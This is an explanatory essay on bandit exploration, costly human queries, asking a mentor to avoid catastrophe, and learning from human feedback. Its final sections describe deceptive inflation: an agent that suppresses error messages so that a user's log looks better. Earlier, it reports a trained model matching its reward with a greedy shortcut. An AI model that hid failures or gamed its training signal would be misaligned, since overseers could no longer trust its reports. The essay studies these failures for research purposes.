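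Language models were much better at suggesting which actions to try. Harris and Slivkins asked a small model, Mistral-7B, to pick ten films out of 1,682 and then ran UCB on those ten. Over 1,000 rounds this earned about 735 points, compared with 570 for ten random films. A standard algorithm can't try every film in 1,000 rounds, so a good shortlist helps even if the language model makes none of the later choices.

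### Training models to explore

Summaries help because the model no longer has to do the arithmetic itself. *EVOLvE* (2024) also gives the model quantities that a bandit algorithm would use, or trains it on examples of the algorithm's choices. With this support, smaller models beat larger ones but still did worse than the best algorithms. In a contextual problem where few situations repeat, however, there may be no short table of averages to put in the prompt.

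Reinforcement learning can also increase exploration. Schmied and colleagues trained the smallest Gemma model on bandit rewards, which raised the share of actions it tried by 12 percentage points, to about half. Adding a reward bonus of 1 for trying each new action raised that share to 70%. Training the model on UCB's choices instead gave it regret comparable to UCB's.

However, a model can achieve low regret without learning to explore reliably. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on five-action problems of 50 rounds and tested them over 300 rounds. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model over 64 runs.

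| Learner | Average reward | Best action's share of rounds | Runs without the best action after round 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy algorithm | 1.01 | 72% | 25% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 5% |
| Model before training | 0.79 | 63% | 0% |
| Trained on UCB's worked calculations | 1.05 | 81% | 6% |
| Reinforcement learning on bandit rewards | 1.01 | 80% | 5% |
| Reinforcement learning for matching UCB | 1.05 | 86% | 9% |

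The last model slightly outperformed the algorithm it was rewarded for copying, but it also gave up on the best action more often, in six runs against the algorithm's three. That difference is weak evidence by itself. The model's written reasoning is a stronger reason for concern, because it shows that the model had settled on a formula in which an action's bonus depends only on how many times that action has been tried. UCB's bonus also grows slowly over the rounds, so every action eventually gets another trial. With the paper's settings, the bonus for an action with three trials rises from 0.57 in round 50 to 0.69 in round 300. Under the model's formula it stays at 0.34, so an action that was unlucky early on may never get a fourth trial.

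The training reward encouraged this shortcut. Late in a run, UCB nearly always takes the action with the highest average reward, so a model can match most of UCB's choices by being greedy.

Copying the calculations had a different weakness. A model trained only on rewards of 0 and 1 made systematic arithmetic errors when given negative rewards, and then often did not use its own results.

### Transformers trained as bandit algorithms

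A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, can also learn a bandit algorithm from scratch. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite work from 2023 showing that transformers can implement Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds.

To train a network to do Thompson sampling, the designer generates many bandit problems, records a history of actions and rewards from each, and trains the network to predict the problem's best action from the history. Suppose there are two actions, A and B. In half of the problems their success rates are 0.7 and 0.4, and in the other half they are 0.4 and 0.7. If the history contains only one attempt, in which A failed, the chance that A is best is $0.3/(0.3+0.6)$, or one in three. A is therefore the right answer in a third of the training examples with this history, and the standard training loss is lowest when the network gives A a probability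 of 1/3. Drawing an action from the network's output probabilities is then Thompson sampling, whereas always taking the most probable action would be greedy.

To imitate LinUCB, the designer gives the network contexts as well and trains it to predict LinUCB's choices. The network's behaviour depends on its training problems whether it imitates LinUCB or Thompson sampling. For Thompson sampling, these problems act as the prior, so a network trained on unrepresentative problems can explore too little, just as a learner with a wrong prior can.

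### From five buttons to long tasks

Krishnamurthy and colleagues regard exploring well in bandits as a prerequisite for harder problems, since the options are listed and each choice gets immediate feedback. A model that never returns to the best of five buttons might also abandon a good approach in a long task. For example, a coding agent might try the right fix for a bug but make a typo, see the test fail, and never try that fix again.

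But a long task often gives the agent more information than a choice between buttons does. An error message may show that a typing error caused the failure, whereas a reward of 0 from a button gives no explanation. File and function names are usually informative, so relying on them may avoid a lot of unnecessary exploration. An agent can also keep notes or run a bandit algorithm as a program. Poor results with buttons may therefore exaggerate how poorly agents explore in long tasks.

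Good results on bandit problems may not carry over to long tasks either. In a long task, the agent has to come up with its own options, and each attempt can change the situation for the next. It may never face the same choice twice, so there are no simple averages to compare, and trying something can do lasting damage. The test of five-action averages on which GPT-5 mini scored perfectly includes none of these difficulties. Even within bandit problems, renaming the actions raised Qwen3's regret from almost zero to nearly the maximum.

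Schmied and colleagues left tests on agent benchmarks to future work, and Austin and colleagues did not test realistic deployments. The newest models in these experiments, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, are also weaker than the best models of late 2026. A more direct test would run the same current models on both bandits and long tasks. Researchers could count how often each model returns to a sound approach after an accidental failure in the long tasks, and check whether the models with the most suffix failures in bandits do so least often.

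## When should the agent ask a human?

In the standard bandit protocol, the learner sees the reward of every action it takes without having to ask for it. When the reward is a person's judgement, someone has to spend time providing it, and checking one long answer to an advice request might take ten minutes. A developer can therefore let the agent decide when to make a query, which is a request for a human's reward judgement or recommended action. How often the agent should ask depends on how much of a person's time a query takes and on whether the agent can recover from the mistakes it makes without asking.

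### Paying to see the reward

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, study a problem they call an active bandit. In each round the agent picks one of $K$ actions and decides whether to pay a fixed query cost $c$. It earns the reward either way, but sees it only if it pays. Regret includes the fees:

$$R(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^* - r_t + c\,q_t\right)\right],$$

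where $\mu^*$ is the best action's mean reward and $q_t$ is 1 if the agent pays in round $t$ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the assistant's reviewers charge the equivalent of $c = 2$ lost approvals per rating. For advice requests, about 11 ratings each of long and brief answers are enough to tell which is better, and together they cost as much as 44 lost approvals. An assistant that bought no ratings and always answered briefly would lose 300 approvals per thousand advice requests. The ratings are clearly worth buying here, but the decision is harder when the gap in approval rates is small.

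### Four kinds of problem

The active bandit belongs to a family of problems called partial monitoring, in which an action's feedback can differ from its reward. The agent knows how rewards and feedback are related, but it may have to infer one action's reward from another action's feedback. An active bandit with $K$ actions is a partial monitoring problem with $2K$ actions, because the agent can take each action with or without asking to see the reward.

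*Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) proved that worst-case regret can grow in only four ways when each round has two possible outcomes, leaving aside some degenerate cases. Until then, according to *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012), researchers knew only that regret was either linear or at most of order $T^{2/3}$. The same four classes also cover problems with more outcomes and linear models. As *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) explains, the class depends on the price of information:

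| Class | Worst-case regret | Price of information | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | The learner needs none | One action is best whatever happens |
| Easy | $\sqrt T$ | Small | Ordinary bandit |
| Hard | $T^{2/3}$ | Heavy | Active bandit |
| Hopeless | $T$ | No action provides it | Two actions that give identical feedback, either of which could be better |

The difficulty of a problem depends on how much reward the agent must give up to get information when two actions are almost equally good. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) describes a toy problem called apple tasting. A grower can sell an apple or taste it. Tasting reveals whether the apple is rotten, but the grower can't sell it afterwards. Selling a rotten apple also costs money, and the grower never finds out that it was rotten.

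Suppose tasting an apple costs 0.2 and selling a rotten one costs 1. If 19% of the apples are rotten, selling an apple costs 0.19 on average, so tasting costs only 0.01 more. The problem is easy because the grower gets information almost for free when the decision is close. In an active bandit, a query costs $c$ however close the decision is.

### Where the two-thirds power comes from

Take two actions whose mean rewards differ by $\Delta$, so that it takes about $1/\Delta^2$ observations to tell them apart. In an ordinary bandit these observations cost about $1/\Delta$ in total, but in an active bandit each one costs $c$, and the total is about $c/\Delta^2$. The agent can also refuse to pay and risk losing $\Delta T$. The hardest gap makes these two costs equal:

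$$\frac{c}{\Delta^2} = \Delta T \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta = \left(\frac{c}{T}\right)^{1/3}, \qquad \text{regret} \approx c^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, this gives:

| Query cost | Hardest gap | Queries | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 2,154 | 215 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 292 | 585 |
| 50 | 0.17 | 34 | 1,710 |

The corresponding figure for an ordinary bandit is 100. *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (Tucker et al., 2023) proves that no algorithm can guarantee a better rate than $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ and gives one that achieves it. For contextual bandits with $d$ features, *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini, 2025) proves an upper bound of order $(cKd)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. The learner in that paper can pay to see the reward of any action, including ones it didn't take, and the bound holds even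 if an adversary fixes the rewards in advance.

As with ordinary bandits, a fixed problem with a clear best action can be much easier than the worst case suggests. *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) presents an algorithm that needs only about $\log T$ queries on such a problem.

### Deciding when to stop paying

Krueger and colleagues argue that an active bandit agent should ask all its questions at the start. If it doesn't ask in one round, it enters the next with the same information and fewer rounds left to use an answer, so a query can only have become less valuable. In *The Price of Knowledge*, Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026) proved that an agent loses nothing by asking first and then stopping for good, even if some actions cost more to observe than others. This strategy is similar to explore-then-commit, which also has regret of order $T^{2/3}$. Adaptive algorithms do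 better in ordinary bandits because they keep observing rewards while they exploit, but in an active bandit each of those observations has a query cost.

The agent still has to decide when to stop asking, and the usual exploration methods can't help. Optimism and Thompson sampling both choose the option that is best under some plausible model. But in every possible model, taking an action and asking the human is worse by $c$ than taking the same action without asking. An agent using either method would therefore never ask, and so would learn nothing.

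Calculating the value of one more observation doesn't work either. Suppose action A has succeeded in 60 of 100 trials and B in 50 of 100. A will keep the higher average whatever the next reward is, so a single query has no value by itself, though a few hundred queries might show that B is better. The agent therefore has to value whole sequences of queries. Exact dynamic programming can do this for rewards of 0 or 1, but it has to consider on the order of $T^{2K}$ states, or $10^{48}$ for six actions and 10,000 rounds.

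Krueger and colleagues therefore use a rule of thumb, the mind-changing cost heuristic. It estimates how many queries in a row would be needed to make another action look as good as the current favourite:

$$\hat m = \max\left\{1,\ \left\lceil 2\min_i \big((n_i + 1)\,\hat\Delta_i\big)^2 \right\rceil\right\}.$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of observations of action $i$, $\hat\Delta_i$ is the amount by which it trails the favourite, and the minimum is over the other actions. The agent pays if

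$$c\,\hat m < \alpha \times (\text{expected regret from committing to the favourite now}),$$

where the designer chooses $\alpha$. Otherwise it commits to the favourite and never pays again. While it is still paying, a standard bandit algorithm chooses the actions.

For example, suppose the closest rival has 9 observations and trails by 0.2. Then $\hat m = 2 \times (10 \times 0.2)^2 = 8$, and at $c = 2$ the cost of changing the agent's decision would be about 16. If committing now has an expected regret of 45, an agent with $\alpha = 1$ keeps asking. With 99 observations and the same gap, $\hat m$ is 800 and the cost is 1,600, so the agent would almost certainly stop asking.

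The researchers tested the rule on six actions with success rates of 0.7, 0.5 and four times 0.4, over 10,000 rounds with $c = 2$. An agent that picked one action at random and never asked would lose about 2,300 on average. They compared the rule with an agent that chose actions in the same way but stopped asking at a preset time. The rule had slightly lower average regret and was much less sensitive to $\alpha$ than the other agent was to its stopping time. In further tests with query costs of 2 and 50, the rule never quite beat the best alternative but did reasonably well at both, while methods that ignored the cost sometimes did badly.

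Kirschner and colleagues recommend a more general method, information-directed sampling, which achieves nearly the best worst-case rate in all four classes. It chooses its action probabilities to minimise

$$\frac{(\text{estimated regret})^2}{\text{information gained}}.$$

This method does ask, because an agent that never asks gains no information, which makes the ratio infinite. Suppose the agent might be losing up to $\delta$ per round with its favourite action, and it has one kind of query, which adds $c$ to the loss each time. If it asks with probability $p$, the ratio is proportional to $(\delta + pc)^2/p$, which is smallest at $p = \delta/c$. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $c = 2$, the agent asks in 5% of rounds. As it learns, $\delta$ shrinks and it asks less often. If $\delta$ shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of queries, the agent makes on the order of $(T/c)^{2/3}$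 queries, which matches the calculation above.

### Saving queries for the right contexts

In a contextual bandit, asking as early as possible can be a mistake. *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning* (Efroni, Merlis et al., 2021) studies agents that have a limited budget of queries instead of a price for each query. If contexts are random, an agent can spend each query as soon as it becomes available and still do nearly as well as possible. But if an adversary shows one context whenever the budget grows and another at all other times, the agent spends every query on the first context and learns nothing about the second. Its regret is then at least $T/4$ on some problem, even if the budget covers half of the $T$ rounds.

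The same thing could happen by accident. An agent that received ten queries every morning and used them at once would never ask about requests that arrive only in the evening. To prevent this, Efroni and colleagues have the agent ask only if the confidence interval for its chosen action is wide compared with $1/\sqrt{B}$, where $B$ is the query budget so far. With a budget of 400 queries, $1/\sqrt{B}$ is 0.05, so an interval of width 0.2 would justify a query and one of width 0.01 would not.

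### Handing difficult decisions to an expert

A human can also choose the action, which helps when exploring is risky. In *MixUCB* (Su, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), the agent first finds the action with the highest upper confidence bound, as LinUCB does. It then calculates a lower bound on that action's reward. If the two bounds are at least a set threshold apart, a human expert chooses the action instead.

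As with LinUCB, the distance between the two bounds limits how much reward a decision can lose. So each decision the agent makes alone loses less than the threshold, as long as the agent's confidence set contains the true reward function.

The agent must learn from the expert's choices, because otherwise its uncertainty might never shrink and it could keep asking forever. For linear rewards with $d$ features, Su and colleagues prove that the number of queries is at most of order $d^2\log T$ divided by the square of the threshold. Halving the threshold therefore quadruples this bound.

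Three kinds of expert feedback were tested in a simulation with three actions and about 300 rounds. An agent that saw only the expert's action stopped asking for help after about 100 rounds. Agents that also saw the action's reward, or saw predicted rewards for every action, stopped in under 30 rounds. None had the very low average rewards that LinUCB had when exploring on its own.

However, the two agents that received the expert's actions earned less in total than LinUCB. Their simulated expert was unreliable. Given two actions whose rewards differed by 0.3, it would pick the better one only 57% of the time. In Su and colleagues' theory, the agent's regret bound is no worse than LinUCB's only if the expert's average loss per decision is at most of order $d/\sqrt T$. With $d = 10$ features and $T = 10{,}000$ rounds, that is about 0.1, ignoring constants.

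Asking was more useful on real data. The researchers used two medical classification datasets and a robot-feeding task like the one Gordon and colleagues studied. LinUCB did poorly because linear models predicted the rewards badly, while the agents that learned from the expert's actions did well. Part of their advantage on the medical data arose because the expert always gave the correct label.

An agent has better reason to ask a human when it is uncertain about rewards than when its policy is undecided between actions. *Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback* (Seraj, Meng and Sylvain, 2025) proposes asking when the policy's entropy exceeds a threshold. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over actions. For two actions, it is 0.69 for an even split and 0.20 for a 95–5 split. The rule works with any policy that assigns probabilities to actions, including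 neural networks without confidence bounds. But an agent may keep asking after learning that two actions are equally good, because its policy can still split evenly between them. It also won't ask when its policy strongly favors the wrong action.

### When a mistake is final

Limiting each decision to a small loss is still not enough if that loss is a chance of disaster. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of causing an irreparable accident in each of $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ rounds. Its total regret, measured as the sum of these chances, is 1,000, which equals $\sqrt T$, the rate that bandit theorists usually aim for. But the chance of getting through all the rounds without an accident is $0.999^{1{,}000{,}000}$, which is less than $10^{-434}$.

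Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, built a model for this situation. In each round the agent sees an input $x_t$ and either chooses an action $a_t$ or asks a mentor. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, a_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. Payoffs multiply, because the agent has to get through every round. If the mentor's policy is $\pi^m$, regret is the difference between the mentor's and the agent's overall chances of avoiding catastrophe:

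$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, a_t).$$

The agent never sees a payoff, because in practice people can observe whether an accident happened but not how likely it was. The agent can learn only by asking the mentor, who shows it what they would do.

Plaut and colleagues want the total regret to approach zero as $T$ grows, which is much stricter than the usual requirement that average regret approach zero. The share of rounds in which the agent asks a human must also shrink.

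To use the mentor's answers on new inputs, the agent needs some link between similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization: for some constant $L$ and any inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

If $L = 1$ and two inputs are 0.01 apart, copying the mentor's action from one to the other raises the chance of catastrophe by at most one percentage point.

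### Why occasional questions can fail

Even with this assumption, an agent that asks in a shrinking share of rounds will almost certainly cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Plaut and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret of any such agent approaches 1, the maximum, as $T$ grows.

The proof uses two actions and random inputs between 0 and 1, and divides that interval into equal sections. In each section, one action is safe and the other carries a small risk, which is zero at the section's edges and highest in the middle. Since both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. The mentor's answer in one section therefore provides no information about any other.

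With a million rounds, 10,000 sections, 1,000 queries and $L = 1$, the queries reach at most a tenth of the sections. In the others the agent has to guess, so it takes the risky action in about 45% of all rounds. Each of these 450,000 wrong guesses has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe, and a 1 in 40,000 chance on average. Over all of them, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is only about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would have been perfectly safe.

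The proof requires far more sections than queries but far fewer sections than rounds. If there were a million sections, the risks would be so small that even an agent that was wrong in every round would avoid catastrophe at least 60% of the time.

### Asking about unfamiliar inputs

The impossible case requires a mentor whose policy can follow any pattern across the sections. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that isn't too complex. One way to measure complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the policies in the class can produce every possible combination of two actions. For example, policies that choose one action below some cut-off and the other above it have a VC dimension of 1. When they use this measure, they also assume that inputs come from distributions that don't concentrate too heavily on small regions.

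Their algorithm combines these policies with a check for unfamiliar inputs. It uses Hedge, a standard algorithm that weights policies in the same way as Exp4. In each round:

1. With a fixed probability, the agent asks the mentor. Hedge then reduces the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
2. In the other rounds, Hedge draws a policy at random according to the weights, and this policy proposes an action.
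3. The agent compares the input with stored examples of the mentor taking the proposed action. If none is within a set distance, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

Hedge limits how often the agent differs from the mentor, and the familiarity check limits the harm when it does. With one input dimension, $L = 1$ and a million rounds, the agent asks at random in 10% of rounds and treats an input as familiar if a matching example is within 0.0001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it makes about 100 mistakes, each adding at most 0.0001 to the chance of catastrophe, so its regret is about 0.01.

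For inputs with $n$ dimensions, the number of queries is of order $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ and the regret is of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$. At a million rounds, again without constants and logarithms, the rates are:

| Input dimensions | Share of rounds with a query | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.06 |
| 5 | 53% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 72% | 0.52 |

With ten dimensions, the agent asks the mentor in most rounds, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe can still be 52 percentage points below the mentor's. Closely covering a ten-dimensional space takes an enormous number of examples, so the algorithm has to treat an input as familiar when it is within about 0.27 of an earlier example. The agent would need $10^{42}$ rounds before it asked in only 10% of them.

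An active bandit agent can stop asking once it is confident enough. This agent never stops completely, because an unfamiliar input can arrive in any round and it keeps asking random questions until the end.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

The guarantee compares the agent with the mentor, so it is only as good as the mentor. A mentor with a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe per round would have only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over a million rounds, and an agent with a regret of 0.01 would have a 36% chance. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for it. The mentor must also be available to answer immediately, about 100,000 times even in the one-dimensional case. The model also requires the mentor to understand the situation well enough to act safely, which may not hold for a tired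 reviewer or a very complicated task.

Local generalization depends on how the agent measures similarity. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would wrongly treat them as similar. Similarity can be even more misleading with computer commands, where one extra character can make a command delete a whole disk instead of a temporary folder.

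The agent doesn't have to know $L$ or build the right representation itself, but it needs accurate distances to its stored examples. In practice this requires a nearly perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. Without the assumption, a single deviation from the mentor could be fatal, and the 2024 paper proves that avoiding catastrophe is impossible even for some simple policy classes.

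The designer must also know a policy class that contains the mentor's policy. A larger class is more likely to contain it but takes longer to search. The algorithm approximates the class with a finite set of policies, and its running time is proportional to the size of that set. With the settings of the one-dimensional example, the bound on this size is 410,000 for a VC dimension of 1 and about $10^{28}$ for a VC dimension of 5.

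### When actions change the future

The 2024 model measures only whether the agent avoids catastrophe. The 2025 paper adds ordinary rewards and lets actions change later situations, sometimes permanently. These changes extend the problem from contextual bandits to full reinforcement learning.

The paper illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". The agent makes one choice at the start, between an action that leads to high rewards forever and one that leads to low rewards forever. Nothing indicates which is which, so an agent without outside help can only guess.

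Some earlier definitions of regret don't capture this failure because they measure the agent's performance only in the situations it reaches. Once the agent is in Hell, every action is equally bad, so it appears to be doing as well as possible. The 2025 paper instead compares the total rewards of the mentor and the agent when both start from the same place. An agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven then has a regret of almost $T$.

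With a mentor, local generalization and a known policy class, the new algorithm's regret and number of queries are both of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. It uses the same two ideas, a learner that imitates the mentor and a check for unfamiliar inputs. The proof shows that if an algorithm can keep the total risk of catastrophe close to the mentor's, it must also reach similar situations and so earn similar rewards. The bound on the extra risk shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, and multiplying it by the number of rounds $T$ gives the bound on regret.

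At a million rounds with one dimension, the agent asks in about 3% of rounds and loses about 0.03 per round on average. With ten dimensions, these figures rise to about 53% and 0.53. Modern systems often represent text with a thousand numbers or more, and for a thousand dimensions the rate gives 99%. The actual figure could be much lower if the inputs vary in only a few directions, but the bound doesn't guarantee this.

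The researchers say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It learns only from queries, so they suggest first giving it a dataset of the mentor's past decisions, which would make many inputs familiar from the first round. They also mention learning from near misses, as people do when food poisoning makes them more careful, but their model can't represent a bad experience that the agent survives and learns from.

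## What if the human cannot see, or does not yet know, what is best?

Real people often don't know a safe action, unlike the mentor in Plaut and colleagues' work, who always does. A user may still be finding out what they like, a reviewer may see only a log of what an agent did, and many people are consistently wrong about certain subjects. The learner still gets feedback in all these cases, and it can have low regret as measured by that feedback while serving the person badly.

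### A human who is still learning

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, studied a robot that helps a person who is learning their own preferences, such as someone trying out ways to organise a desk. Each round has three steps:

1. The human suggests an action, based on the actions and rewards so far.
2. The robot takes that action or a different one. It knows all the suggestions and its own past actions, but none of the rewards.
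3. The human sees which action the robot took and what reward it earned.

Helping is easy if the human already knows the best action and only slips occasionally. Suppose the suggestions are independent, and the human suggests action $a$ with probability $f_a$ and the best action $a^*$ most often. The robot can then take whichever action the human has suggested most often so far. Its expected regret is at most

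$$\sum_{a \ne a^*} \frac{\Delta(a)}{\left(\sqrt{f_{a^*}} - \sqrt{f_a}\right)^2},$$

however many rounds there are. For advice requests, where long answers win 0.3 more approvals than brief ones, a user who suggests the right style 90% of the time limits the total loss to 0.75 approvals. If the user is right only 60% of the time, the limit is about 15. A bandit learner that sees every reward can't do this well in the long run, because its regret has to grow like $\log T$. The robot's advantage is that the human has already done the learning.

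The same robot can fail badly if the human is a greedy learner. In the earlier example of a steady action and a better but risky one, if the first trial of the risky action goes badly, the human suggests the steady one from then on. The robot follows these suggestions, so it never tries the risky action again. It cannot distinguish them from the suggestions of an expert who knows that the steady action is better.

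The robot can prevent this by exploring on the human's behalf. For example, it could take the risky action in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which uses only 100 of the first 10,000 rounds. The human sees the rewards, so their average for the risky action settles near its true value of 0.7, above the steady action's 0.5, and their suggestions change. Chan and colleagues proved that with such a schedule, average regret shrinks to zero for any human who most often suggests the action with the highest average so far.

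### Win-stay, lose-shift

Some people who learn badly alone are very easy to help. A "win-stay, lose-shift" human suggests the last action again if it earned a reward of 1, and otherwise suggests a different one. Alone, with two actions whose approval rates are 0.7 and 0.4, this human chooses the worse action in a third of all rounds. That loses an average of 0.1 per round compared with always choosing the better action, and the loss never shrinks. But each suggestion reveals the previous reward, so a robot that knows the human's rule can run any bandit algorithm as if it saw the rewards itself.

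In the following example, the robot runs LinUCB with a separate feature for each style of answer and with $\lambda = \alpha = 1$.

| Round | Human suggests | Robot infers that the last reward was | Robot takes | Reward (only the human sees it) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brief | – | Brief | 0 |
| 2 | Long | 0 | Long | 1 |
| 3 | Long | 1 | Long | 1 |
| 4 | Long | 1 | Long | 0 |
| 5 | Brief | 0 | Long | 1 |
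| 6 | Long | 1 | Long | … |

In round 5, the human suggests a brief answer in response to a single failure. The robot has inferred that long answers succeeded in two of three trials and that the only brief answer failed. Long answers score 1.0 and brief answers score 0.71, so the robot overrules the suggestion.

Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated humans, four actions and 50 rounds, and trained the robot by reinforcement learning. The win-stay, lose-shift human had an average regret of 3.5 with the robot's help, compared with 3.2 for the best simulated human without help. Across human strategies, the human and robot tended to do better together when the human's first five suggestions carried more information about the best action (the correlation with regret was −0.82).

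### When the robot misjudges the human

These results require the robot to know how the human learns. The next table shows how much the robot changed the total reward over 50 rounds when it had the right model of the human, and when it wrongly assumed the human was an expert who sometimes makes mistakes.

| Human's strategy | Right model | Assumed an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
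| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper confidence bounds with noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index (close to optimal) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Treating a learner as an expert did harm in four of the five cases. The robot's model of the learner didn't always have to be exact, though. A robot trained to help the greedy human also helped the next three in the table.

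Even an exact model of the human's bias may be of little use to the robot. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) simulated a human who gives too much weight to losses, and gave the robot an exact model of this bias. When the riskier action was better, the human earned 82 alone and 84 with the robot, a gain that was not statistically significant, while an unbiased learner earned 100. When the safer action was better, the human's caution helped, and the robot's correction lowered earnings from 161 to 159.

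Learning from choices can also take much longer than learning from rewards. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies a system whose users are still learning what they like. The system sees only whether they accept or reject its recommendations, not their rewards. To find the best item with an error probability of $\delta$, it needs on the order of $1/\delta$ interactions, while a learner that sees rewards needs only about $\log(1/\delta)$. Cutting the error probability from 1% to 0.1% therefore takes about ten times as many interactions for this system, compared with about one and a half times as many for a learner that sees rewards.

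A human's choices also don't show how much better the best action is than the others. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that the human's regret grows more slowly than $T$. An observer who always names the human's previous action as the best then has regret at most 1 higher than the human's. But no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the rewards. For example, a user who settles on long answers behaves the same way whether short ones are slightly worse or useless, so an assistant can't tell from this behaviour whether long answers are worth the extra length.

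### A human who sees only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses preference training when the human sees only some of what the AI system did. The human forms a belief about the rest and judges each option by its expected value under that belief. Standard training treats these judgements as if the human had seen everything, so it maximises a policy's apparent value, $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, instead of its true value, $J(\pi)$.

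The human can overestimate some outcomes and underestimate others. Lang and colleagues average each kind of error over the outcomes that a policy produces, and define two failures relative to the truly best policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent value.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error but a lower true value. It gives up something of real value to make a better impression, like a student who spends a whole meeting proving how much work they did and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

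Neither definition depends on the system's intentions. Lang and colleagues proved that if events fully determine what the human sees, and the best policy doesn't look best, then any worse policy that does look best shows at least one of these failures.

In one example, an agent installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 to the user. It can then try to install CUDA, a package that runs computations on the graphics card. Success adds 10, a failure recorded in the log subtracts 5, and a hidden failure subtracts 6. The installation works half the time. The user reads only the log, and the agent can suppress error messages when it runs the command.

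If the log mentions only the driver, the agent either stopped there, for a total value of 1, or hid a failure, for a total of −5. Suppose the user thinks these are equally likely and so values such a log at −2.

| Plan | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA with normal logging | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 |

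The agent chooses its plan before it knows whether the installation will work, so this is a bandit with three actions. A learner trained on the user's judgements will choose to hide errors, a behaviour called deceptive inflation.

A more suspicious user would prevent this, because hiding errors stops looking best once the user thinks that a log without CUDA means a hidden failure with a probability above 5/6. But suspicion can cause overjustification. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time and the user thinks that a log without CUDA means a hidden failure with a probability of 90%. Stopping after the driver is now the best plan and has a true value of 1, but its apparent value is $1 - 0.9 \times 6 = -4.4$. Trying to install CUDA with normal logging has a true and apparent value of −2.5, the highest apparent value of the three plans. The agent will therefore attempt an installation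 that will probably fail, because the log will show that it hid nothing.

### When the blind spot is known

Even if the designers know exactly what the user sees and believes, more than one set of values may explain the user's judgements. Lang and colleagues prove that two sets of values give the same feedback if, apart from a constant, the differences between them average to zero under the user's belief after every possible observation.

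This happens in the CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, and both outcomes are worth 11 to the user. If the user thinks suppression and normal logging are equally likely given that log, the feedback would be the same with success worth 21 under suppression and 1 without it. Hiding errors would then be worth $0.5 \times 21 + 0.5 \times (-5) = 8$, and normal logging would be worth −1.5. So even a learner with a perfect model of the user could decide to hide errors. More feedback of the same kind won't help, as in the "hopeless" class of partial monitoring problems.

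One well-chosen example can sometimes show how much an evaluator cares about something they missed. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an evaluator who rates blocks of code and misses the only security vulnerability among them. The ratings don't show how much vulnerabilities matter to the evaluator, so even a reward function that favours them fits the data perfectly. Suppose the evaluator also rates an identical block, but this time notices the vulnerability. If the first block gets a 1 and the new one a −4, the reward function must assign −5 to a vulnerability.

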